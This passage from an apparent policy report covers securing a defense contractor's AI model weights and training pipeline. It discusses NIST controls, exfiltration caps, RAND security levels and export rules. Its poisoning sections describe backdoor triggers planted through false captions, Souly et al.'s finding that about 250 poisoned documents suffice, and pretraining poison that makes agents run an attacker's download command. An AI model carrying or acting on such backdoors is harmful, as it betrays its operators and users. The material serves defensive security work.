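| Access | Two-person approval | One malicious insider | Access control (800-53) | Recommended |
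| Use | Hardware-protected execution | An intruder who controls the server | System and communications protection (800-53) | Recommended |
| Copying | Logs that trace actions to individuals | Copies nobody knows about | Audit and accountability (800-171) | Required |
| Copying | A hardware cap on outbound traffic | Theft over the network | System and communications protection (800-53) | Recommended |
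| Release | Review and approval of changes | The wrong model in service | Configuration management (800-171) | Required |
| Destruction | Wipe or destroy storage media | Recovery from a discarded disk | Media protection (800-171) | Required |

### What may enter the repository

Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and systems subject to foreign influence or control, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The section names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund that backs it. Contractors may not use the banned systems either. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for scientific research, training, evaluation and some national security work, such as counterterrorism.

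The ban is easy to apply to a model that comes straight from DeepSeek but much harder for models adapted from it. Chinese companies publish many of the open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that developers elsewhere adapt and rename. If an American startup trained one of them on photographs of ships and sold the result to Pellworth, the seller would be American, but most of what the model had learned would have come from the Chinese company's training. Pellworth should treat such a model as banned unless the Navy says otherwise in writing, and should ask its current supplier which model, if any, the 100-billion-parameter model was built from.

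Other open-weight models are allowed, and they have an advantage for government work because a contractor can run them on its own machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft that contractors may choose to follow, notes this advantage but warns that malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. Supporting software is also a risk. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package called torchtriton into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used training framework.

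Pellworth should therefore receive every outside model on an isolated machine. An engineer there computes the file's hash, a short string calculated from all of its contents, and compares it with a hash the developer supplied through a separate channel. If even one weight differs, the hashes won't match. The engineer then scans the file. Some older model formats can run code as they load, so a careful repository operator uses the isolated machine to convert models to a format that holds only numbers and labels.

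SP 800-171 requires scans of files from external sources, but an ordinary antivirus product can satisfy that requirement and still miss code hidden in a model file. No scanner reliably finds the kind of hidden behavior described in *BadEdit*, which exists only in the values of the weights.

**The proposed bill of materials.** A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a buyer can tell whether it contains a part with a known flaw. The explanatory statement that accompanied the FY2026 defense act said the Pentagon's policies on these lists should also apply to AI systems "where feasible". Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes a standard version with seven parts:

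1. a model card, covering the model's design, origin, performance and known biases;
2. a data card, covering the training and test data;
3. a record of how the developer trained the model, including intermediate checkpoints;
4. a list of all pre-trained models and outside weights in the system, with their origins and licenses;
5. a list of software dependencies;
6. the results of adversarial security tests;
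7. the government's rights in each component.

The fourth part would help most with Section 1532, because it would reveal a Chinese model sold under an American label. It would also catch licensing problems, since some popular downloadable models have terms that forbid commercial use. But a bill of materials is reliable only if the supplier is honest, and Pellworth's supplier is unlikely to describe its training data in detail for such a small customer. The list also omits a hash of the weights, which would take very little effort to add and which the Navy would need to match the paperwork to the file it received.

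Courtney's proposal is not a requirement, and any intake check will compete with the Pentagon's wish for speed. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memo calls for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A hash comparison takes minutes, but finding out where a model's training data came from could easily take the full 30 days.

### Signing, encryption and keys

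After a model passes intake, Pellworth signs it. The signing software uses a private key to produce a signature from the file's hash, and every machine that loads the model uses the matching public key to check the signature. A machine should refuse to load a file that fails the check. The check protects against someone who swaps or edits the model after approval, but not before it. Whoever controls the private key can make any file look approved, so the key needs at least as much protection as the weights.

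SP 800-171 focuses on confidentiality, so it has no requirement to sign or verify weights. SP 800-53 does include integrity checks, and agencies normally select them for systems they rate moderate or high. Pellworth could therefore have to verify the model when it loads into the Navy's inference service but not while the same file sits in Pellworth's own repository, where an attacker would have months to alter it. Existing standards also do not sufficiently cover the integrity and access controls of checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

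SP 800-171 requires contractors to protect the confidentiality of stored CUI. In practice, they nearly always do this by encrypting it, though they may use other safeguards. If they rely on encryption, they must manage the keys and use cryptography validated under the federal standard, FIPS 140. Pellworth could buy excellent encryption software and still fail to meet this requirement because nobody had submitted that version for validation.

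Who controls the encryption keys matters more than which algorithm is used. If the repository's administrators can also retrieve the keys, encryption protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but not against an administrator or an intruder using an administrator's account. It is safer to keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, controlled by staff who don't administer the repository. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the strictest published design, which puts keys in a secure element inside each AI accelerator (the specialized chip that runs the model), where the host server cannot read them.

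### People with access

SP 800-171 requires Pellworth to limit the repository to authorized users, give each user only the access their job requires, and divide duties so that no one can do harm alone. It does not specifically require two people to approve a sensitive action. SP 800-53 includes that control as AC-3(2), but NIST leaves it out of the standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. SP 800-172, NIST's supplement for high-value CUI, also includes it, but the Pentagon did not select it when choosing requirements from the supplement for the top CMMC level.

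Two-person approval suits weights well because engineers rarely have a good reason to export a full copy, so the extra step would delay few people. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing it with software or with cryptography that splits a secret between two people, so that neither can decrypt the file alone. Pellworth should require it for exporting weights, signing a release, changing the outbound traffic limit and deleting logs. It would fail if a manager approved every request without reading it, which is likely in a small company.

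*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found that experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. To get around this disagreement, the report suggests having researchers work through a restricted interface that runs experiments on the model without letting anyone copy the weights. Pellworth could do this for most of its staff, but the engineers who maintain the interface would still need deeper access.

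**Logging.** Pellworth must keep audit records that trace actions to individual users, and must protect them from alteration. A log of file reads isn't very useful on its own, because a server reads all 200 gigabytes whenever it starts the model. Useful records also show which machine received the file, who approved the transfer and which job needed it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping access and version histories for models to establish provenance and detect unusual behavior. The logs should be stored on a system that the repository's administrators don't control.

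**Insiders.** SP 800-171 requires contractors to screen people before giving them access to CUI, remove access promptly when they leave, and provide training on the signs of an insider threat. It does not require an ongoing insider threat program with a dedicated team, which SP 800-53 describes and classified contractors must have. Thiergart and colleagues go much further, with five tiers of staff vetting and monitoring based on access to weights and critical infrastructure. They leave open whether a private company can, without government help, vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

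A contractor's suppliers can also give attackers a way in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through access given to a third-party contractor. Gaining access to a model is different from copying its weights, but a careless supplier with access to a weight repository creates the same weakness. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders because of their autonomy. If Pellworth lets a coding agent work in the repository, the agent needs its own account with narrow permissions rather than an engineer's login.

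### Protecting weights while they run

Encryption at rest does not protect weights while the model is running. The accelerator needs the decrypted weights to compute an answer, so they must exist somewhere in that form. An intruder who controls the server at that point may be able to copy them from memory.

Confidential computing narrows the gap by having the processor create a protected area that the operating system and the server's administrators can't read. The processor also produces a signed record, called an attestation, of its identity and the software it has loaded. A key server checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the hardware and software are approved. The weights then travel encrypted and become readable only inside the protected area. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for weight security, though RAND did not consider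 the technology ready for production in mid-2024.

Confidential computing still has weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a separate processor for memory isolation and code verification, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for commercial products. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none would reveal alone. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights, partly for national security settings where today's protected areas aren't strong enough. Confidential computing is worth having for Pellworth if its cloud provider offers it, but no standard clause requires it.

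### How long it takes to steal 200 gigabytes

A model of this size is unusually awkward to steal over a slow connection, which gives the defender an option that doesn't exist for a stolen password or a two-page memo. The time needed is the file size in bits divided by the speed of the link:

time in seconds = (bytes × 8) ÷ bits per second

Pellworth's 200-gigabyte file contains 1.6 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a normal speed for an office network, copying it out takes about 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, it takes about 18.5 days.

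| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 50 GB | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Adapter | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |

A cap of one megabit per second need not slow the Navy's analysts, because the link could still carry about 60 answers a second at 300 words (about two kilobytes) each. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder who controls the software could otherwise raise it. They place this measure under SC-7(10), the SP 800-53 control on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data).

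The table also shows that the adapter, which contains everything the model learned from the Navy's images, could be stolen in an afternoon even with the cap. To make its theft take 18.5 days as well, Pellworth would have to cut the link to 10 kilobits per second, too slow to send even one answer a second. Thiergart and colleagues state that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to cross the boundary. The cap therefore protects the commercial developer's investment better than the Navy's information, and Pellworth must rely on encryption and access control for the adapter.

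A cap on outbound traffic helps only if someone monitors that traffic. Eighteen days is plenty of time to notice a steady outbound stream, but an intruder who goes unnoticed for a month gets the whole file. Compressing the weights shortens the theft but makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a single uncapped connection removes the protection entirely. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work.

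Limiting traffic on the link does not stop thefts that bypass it. An employee can carry out a drive, and a thief can target a copy of the commercial model on Pellworth's ordinary company network. A customer may be able to imitate the model by collecting its answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the methods behind a model can leak in a brief conversation. A traffic limit also does not prevent sabotage, which needs only a small inbound change.

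### Release and destruction

Under the cap, Pellworth would need 18.5 days to send each model update from its repository to the Navy's cloud, which is too slow. Under the Thiergart design, large transfers go on encrypted physical media. Pellworth should send the key separately. The media protection family in SP 800-171 applies during transport. It requires contractors to control access to the media, keep track of it, and encrypt any CUI on it unless they use physical safeguards instead.

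Before a model is released, someone should confirm that its weights are the version the testers approved. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a mechanism that requires final human approval before a model moves into production, because weak controls can let an incorrect or unapproved model through by accident. Contractors already have to review and approve changes to systems that hold CUI. Whether new weights count as a system change is debatable, so Pellworth's own procedures should require the same review and approval for them.

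When the contract ends, Pellworth must wipe or destroy media that held CUI before reusing or discarding it. Deleting the main file leaves copies in backups, on training servers, in cloud snapshots and on the drives used for delivery, and the log of copies is the only practical way to find them all. If Pellworth encrypted every copy under a key it used for nothing else, it can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key.

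### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND introduced a scale that grades a repository by the kind of attacker it can withstand, which none of the federal standards discussed so far does. RAND interviewed experts from government, information security and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. It then set out the measures needed against each group, with each level including the measures from the levels below it.

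| Level | Likely to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, audit trail, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, managed keys, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, multiparty approval, SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, FedRAMP High |
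| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to top secret compartmented information |

SP 800-171 is one of many items RAND lists for SL3. A contractor that meets all 110 SP 800-171 requirements has therefore done part of what RAND thinks necessary against organized criminals and disgruntled employees, and little of what it thinks necessary against a foreign intelligence service. Pellworth's Navy contract makes it an obvious target for such a service.

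The scale has limits as a contract term. RAND designed it to address theft and excluded sabotage. RAND also described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones. A clause that said only "achieve SL4" would therefore lead to disputes over what it required. More precise text is on the way. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included sessions on a RAND SL3 standard and on an SL5 supplement to NIST's controls.

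### Work on the highest level

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, RAND's lead researcher on the earlier report, called for a government program to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting and buildings. It estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate covers a national program of government-owned sites, so Pellworth can't use it to work out the cost of a single secure repository.

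The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI developers and security specialists, published the Thiergart draft in March 2026. The draft plans for an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Engineers would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, and run only tested and signed code there. The surrounding network would have no outside connections. The draft covers the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for buildings and chips, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

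RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that companies could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology if the facilities only run finished models. The companies would have to use devices that let data flow in only one direction, and accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The restriction to finished models explains much of the difference in outlook, because a finished model does the same job every day, whereas researchers who train models constantly need new code and data. Such a building might suit Pellworth's imagery service, but not its training cluster.

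Leading developers appear to be well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside commentary, puts their security at roughly SL3. Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks. Those criticisms concern the companies' published plans in 2025, and their actual security may be better.

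Anthropic has published the most about its position. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard it adopted with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic numbers its security levels differently from RAND. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the standard covers threats from criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not from states that target Anthropic specifically. The commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that Anthropic's policy at the time promised a higher standard against state-level theft, but found the promise hard to believe without more of a plan.

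The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is more modest and commits the company to maintain or improve its existing protections. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but says Anthropic cannot commit to following that recommendation unilaterally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company has begun two research projects on unusual approaches to security. In an update to its goals, Anthropic (2026) said it was skeptical that isolated networks, the foundation of the SL5 design, were feasible within one to two years.

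### Should the government demand SL5 from contractors?

Nevo observes that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or hidden sabotage, and that a company spending heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. RAND researchers found that overseers of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries had created compliance regimes because they believed market forces alone were insufficient. A government contract is a natural place to correct these incentives, since the buyer can pay for the extra security and require it equally of every bidder.

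Attackers are also improving. RAND sorted them by the resources they had in 2024, but AI now helps people find and exploit software flaws. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes offensive cyber capability as the biggest driver of change in that report, including in its appendix on weight security. A criminal group with a strong model may soon be able to do what once required a state's resources, and security that was adequate for SL3 would then be too weak. Theft can't be undone, and the necessary buildings and chips take years to produce, so the government will be too late if it waits for a clear case before starting work on them.

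There is little evidence of actual theft, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. A skilled spy would be unlikely to reveal a success, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, but it does make a cost of tens of billions harder to defend.

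Stolen weights also lose value over time. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and methods improve. A rival that can't steal today's model may be able to build its equal in a year or two. That delay can matter a great deal for a cyber weapon or a targeting system, but the Navy might reasonably decide that it doesn't justify an isolated data center for Pellworth's imagery model.

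SL5 at Pellworth also would not protect the developer's own copy of the commercial weights. The Navy would be buying useful protection for its adapter but almost no extra protection for the general capability. The price would also drive small companies out of defense AI and leave the work to a few firms.

The Navy should ask Pellworth for the cheaper measures that SP 800-171 omits (signing, two-person approval, separate custody of keys and an outbound cap) rather than demand SL5. SL5 makes more sense for a few shared facilities that the government could help build, where contractors could run the most sensitive finished models. The top tier in Section 1513 could eventually require something similar for the most capable systems. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum already directs senior officials to work with companies on protocols against the theft and copying of advanced models, as Government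 Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports, but it does not bind contractors.

### Sending weights abroad

Pellworth can violate US export controls even if nobody steals its weights. An export includes sending controlled software or technical information to another country, and can include showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and the Commerce Department controls items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Defense contracts commonly include a clause, DFARS 252.225-7048, that requires compliance with both.

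The commercial model and the adapted one may be regulated by different departments. The general model that Pellworth uses for shipping firms most likely falls under Commerce. An adapter trained to pick out warships from drone images might be a military item, and Pellworth can ask the State Department for a formal ruling. Until it has one, it should not give foreign nationals access to the adapter, which could exclude some of its own engineers from the work.

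Under both sets of regulations, sending unclassified data is not an export if the sender properly encrypts it from end to end and avoids storing it in certain countries. A backup in a foreign data center may therefore be lawful while the keys stay in the United States. If Pellworth gives the key to an engineer abroad, it has made the controlled information available there, regardless of how the file was sent.

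Commerce briefly had a rule specifically for weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, subject to exceptions for trusted destinations and companies. It exempted open-weight models. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. For Pellworth's 100 billion parameters the threshold works out like this:

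10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 167 trillion tokens, several times more than developers had reported using for models of that size, so the rule, which was aimed at the largest developers, would probably not have applied to Pellworth's model. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

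Commerce still had power over models after the withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) includes the episode in its account of a system that amounts to licensing in practice, although the executive order on frontier models disclaims any licensing requirement.

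A contractor that rented access to one of those models would have lost it for 19 days. If it had instead kept a copy in its own repository, it might have been able to keep working, depending on whether the order covered that copy. Pellworth's license should cover what happens to its copy, and to the Navy's service, if the government orders the developer to withdraw the model.

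## Securing the environment where a model is trained

Every adapted model in Pellworth's repository comes out of a training pipeline, and someone who gets into the pipeline can copy or alter a model before anyone signs it. The pipeline is harder to close off than the repository because data, outside code and people have to enter it every day. The data inside a training environment determines which federal contract rules apply, because the rules don't treat training environments as a separate category.

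### Three places to train

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Pellworth fine-tunes its licensed model on CUI. The model's supplier trained it without any government data, and the Navy might later want a version fine-tuned on classified images.

| | No government data | CUI | Classified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Commercial cluster | Contractor's protected environment | Authorized facility |
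| Standard | None from the safeguarding clauses | SP 800-171 Revision 2 | 32 CFR Part 117 and DD Form 254 |
| Who decides the cluster may run | The company | The company, subject to later checks | A government official |
| Staff | Anyone the company hires | Screened, authorized users | Cleared staff with a need to know |
| Network | Internet access | Controlled connections | Approved transfer routes only |
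| Finished weights | The company's to sell | Treated as CUI until the Navy decides | Normally stay on classified systems |

Most of the training happens where the safeguarding clauses don't apply. The supplier pretrained the model on its own commercial cluster. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of general text and images. Pellworth's fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that data and computing.

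Moving from CUI to classified data changes daily work far more than moving from commercial data to CUI. An engineer on the CUI cluster can get a missing software library through an approved download server in minutes. On a classified cluster, somebody has to check the library, carry it in and record the transfer.

### The pipeline for the drone images

Pellworth's boundary for the CUI work includes nearly the whole pipeline, because almost every machine either handles the images or protects a machine that does. "Required" and "recommended" mean the same in this table as they did for the repository.

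| Stage | Inside the boundary | What can go wrong | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Transfer server, image storage | Altered or poisoned files | Provenance records and integrity checks (800-53) | Recommended |
| Labeling | Tools that exchange images and captions with the labeling firm | Leaked images, false captions | Flow-down of SP 800-171; sampling of captions | Flow-down required, sampling recommended |
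| Code and libraries | Build servers, package store | Malicious packages | Limits on which software may run (800-171) | Required |
| Cluster | Accelerators, job scheduler, storage, internal network | One job reads what another left behind | Control of shared resources (800-171) | Required |
| Training run | Job accounts, settings, logs | Unapproved changes, images or captions in logs | Configuration management and audit (800-171) | Required |
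| Checkpoints | Temporary storage, backups | Theft of a forgotten copy | Protection of stored and backed-up CUI (800-171) | Required |
| Evaluation | Test machines, results | Hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss | Independent test data and adversarial tests | Recommended |
| Promotion | Signing station, repository | Release of a file that nobody tested | Approval and hash comparison | Recommended |

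**Data intake.** The Navy's own images are easy to protect. Pellworth can ask the Navy to sign each batch, check the signature on arrival and keep the originals read-only. But Pellworth can't vouch in the same way for the public pictures it will probably mix in so that the model keeps its general skills while it learns about ships.

Large public image collections often consist of links rather than pictures. In a split-view attack, someone buys an expired web domain that the collection still links to and puts a different picture there. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images, at about $60. A developer can catch the switch by comparing each download's hash with the one from the collection's publisher, if the publisher recorded one.

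Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can also get text into training data through public discussion features on websites they don't own. They also built a method, HALFLIFE, to estimate whether such text survives developers' web crawling and filtering. Earlier research had focused on well-known sources such as Wikipedia and had ignored the filtering.

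**Labeling.** The captioning firm must meet SP 800-171 within its own boundary. That keeps the images from leaking, but it doesn't stop an annotator from writing wrong captions on purpose. An annotator who calls warships fishing boats at random makes the whole model worse, and testers would probably notice. A backdoor, a hidden behavior with a trigger like the one in *BadEdit*, is harder to notice. For example, a dishonest annotator might caption every warship with a certain marking on its deck as a cargo vessel and leave every other caption correct. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists visual patterns that people can't perceive among the possible triggers.

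### How little poison it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

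Attacks using 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks using 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker therefore needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, so adding more clean data is a poor defense.

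The fine-tuning experiments are closer to Pellworth's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Whether the attack worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service. They point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages.

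Suppose the captioning firm delivers 500,000 captions, and that 250 bad ones would be enough. If Pellworth checks a random sample, its chance of seeing none of the bad captions is about

(1 − share of captions checked)^250

If Pellworth checks 1,000 captions, it has a 61% chance of missing all 250 bad ones. It would have to check about 6,000 to bring that down to 5%, and the reviewers would still have to recognize a bad caption. The figure of 250 comes from text models that learned to produce gibberish, so the number for an imagery model could be quite different. Still, a spot check of a few hundred captions is clearly too small. Recording who wrote each caption lets Pellworth pull all of an annotator's work once a reviewer finds a single deliberate error, though it doesn't improve the odds of finding one.

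Checking captions also doesn't help with the licensed model, whose training data Pellworth never sees. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison from pretraining would survive everything a careful developer did afterward. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. The poisoned documents looked like routine technical writing and stated that file paths containing a certain company's name called for a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

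The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request that contained such a path. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of these requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on capability tests.

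That attack took around 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, and that result comes from a single training run. Making a model produce nonsense is evidently much easier than making an agent take a specific action useful to the attacker. Neither experiment went beyond 13 billion parameters or used a model that reads images, so the Navy can't use them to estimate how many documents someone would need to compromise Pellworth's supplier. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But Hu and colleagues saw attacks get stronger with model size, and it would be unwise to count on Pellworth's fine-tuning to clean up a model that arrived poisoned.

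Pellworth needs to know where its data came from more than it needs a better filter, because a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. It should record the source, date and person responsible for every batch, and prefer suppliers who can do the same for their pretraining data. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. This works less well for an imagery model, because the harmful act might be leaving a ship out of an answer.

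### Code, cluster and training run

A training job runs on outside software, including the framework, drivers and hundreds of small libraries. Pellworth should copy approved versions to an internal package store, record a hash for each, and stop the cluster from downloading anything directly. SP 800-171 already requires Pellworth to restrict which programs may run. The company should also review its own scripts, since one changed line in the code that loads the images could make it skip every picture of a certain ship.

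The licensed model is also a poorly documented dependency. SecurityWeek reports that researchers who compared models' weights and behavior found that the publisher's name and country don't reliably show where a model came from. Unlike a software manifest, which lists a program's libraries, a weights file doesn't list the models that contributed to it.

The cluster's accelerators constantly exchange data over a fast internal network, which operators often leave unencrypted for speed. SP 800-171 allows an unencrypted network for CUI only if physical safeguards protect the connection, so Pellworth would keep the whole network inside one locked room. The standard also requires contractors to prevent information from passing between users through shared resources. If Pellworth runs commercial jobs on the same accelerators at night, it has to clear their memory and local disks between jobs. Running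 the commercial jobs on a separate cluster costs more but avoids sharing the hardware.

Logs can contain training data, which is easy to overlook. An error message can include the caption that caused the crash, and engineers commonly print a few sample images and answers to check progress. Popular experiment-tracking tools send this material to the vendor's cloud by default. Pellworth should run such a tool inside the boundary and treat its database as CUI.

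For each training run, Pellworth should record the settings, along with hashes of the data, code and starting model. These records give investigators a place to start, but they can't prove that nobody altered the weights. Large training jobs rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, so a rerun usually won't match the original file even if nobody tampered with it.

### Checkpoints, testing and promotion

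Checkpoints take up far more space than the finished model because training software saves working values alongside the weights. A common arrangement uses 14 bytes per parameter. If Pellworth retrained all 100 billion parameters, each checkpoint would take 1.4 terabytes, and hourly saves over five days would fill 168 terabytes. With a one-billion-parameter adapter, the same schedule would produce under two terabytes. Engineers usually write checkpoints to the fastest storage available, where access controls are loose, and forget about them once the run succeeds. A checkpoint from the last hour of training would be valuable to a thief. Pellworth should encrypt checkpoints as it writes them, limit access to the training job's account, and set a date for deleting each one.

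Testers then need images that the model hasn't seen. Courtney quotes the Pentagon's test manual, DoDM 5000.101, which requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The Navy should therefore permanently withhold some images from Pellworth and have someone other than the captioning firm label them. Otherwise, a dishonest annotator could put the same false captions in both the training and test sets, and the model would pass.

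Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal a backdoor, since the clean and poisoned models had matching scores. Testers can try likely triggers, such as unusual markings, file names or phrases, but they can't try every possible one. After the tests, Pellworth compares the hash of the file it tested with the hash of the file it is about to sign, then promotes the model to the repository.

Pellworth has to copy the adapted model onto a classified system for part of the evaluation, because the simulator used in those tests holds classified data on air defenses.

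### Taking a commercial model onto a classified network

To copy a model onto a classified network, the developer first packages the weights with the code that runs them. Facility staff put the package through the same intake checks as any outside model and transfer it on approved media or through a device that lets data flow only inward. Engineers remove any features that contact the developer, such as automatic updates, usage reports or license checks. The model then runs under the facility's authorization.

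A developer doesn't have to own a classified facility for its model to run on a classified network. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the software platform and cloud that put Anthropic's Claude on classified Pentagon networks. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model on the Venado supercomputer after moving the machine to a classified network.

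Keeping the copy current is harder. Courtney found that authorizations in all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer, far beyond the 30 days in Secretary Hegseth's memo. Approval in one place also may not carry over to another. An Army system approved for the main network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

The Pentagon may also replace the model. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it began moving its classified work to other vendors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate in September that about 90% of the transition was complete. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so a customer that changes models has to fine-tune again. Pellworth and the Navy should therefore keep not just the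 adapter but also the labeled images and training code, which they can reuse with a new model.

Files rarely move from a classified system to an unclassified one. Before one does, a trained reviewer has to confirm that it contains nothing classified. A reviewer can check a page of test scores but not a file of a billion numbers, and no accepted test shows that an adapter retains nothing from its training images. The adapter that Pellworth tests in the simulator is a simpler case, because the original never left the CUI cluster. Pellworth can leave the classified copy where it is and bring out only the scores that the reviewer clears.

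For this reason agencies have mostly avoided training on secrets. They use retrieval, in which software looks up documents that the user is allowed to see and adds them to the model's prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. German quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company in this business, on what would happen if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." But retrieval can be attacked through the library of documents it searches. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that added five malicious documents per question to the library and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

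The Pentagon has nevertheless discussed training models on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, citing MIT Technology Review, companies would train separate military copies of their models in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could give people information above their clearance.

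### Is a model trained on classified data classified?

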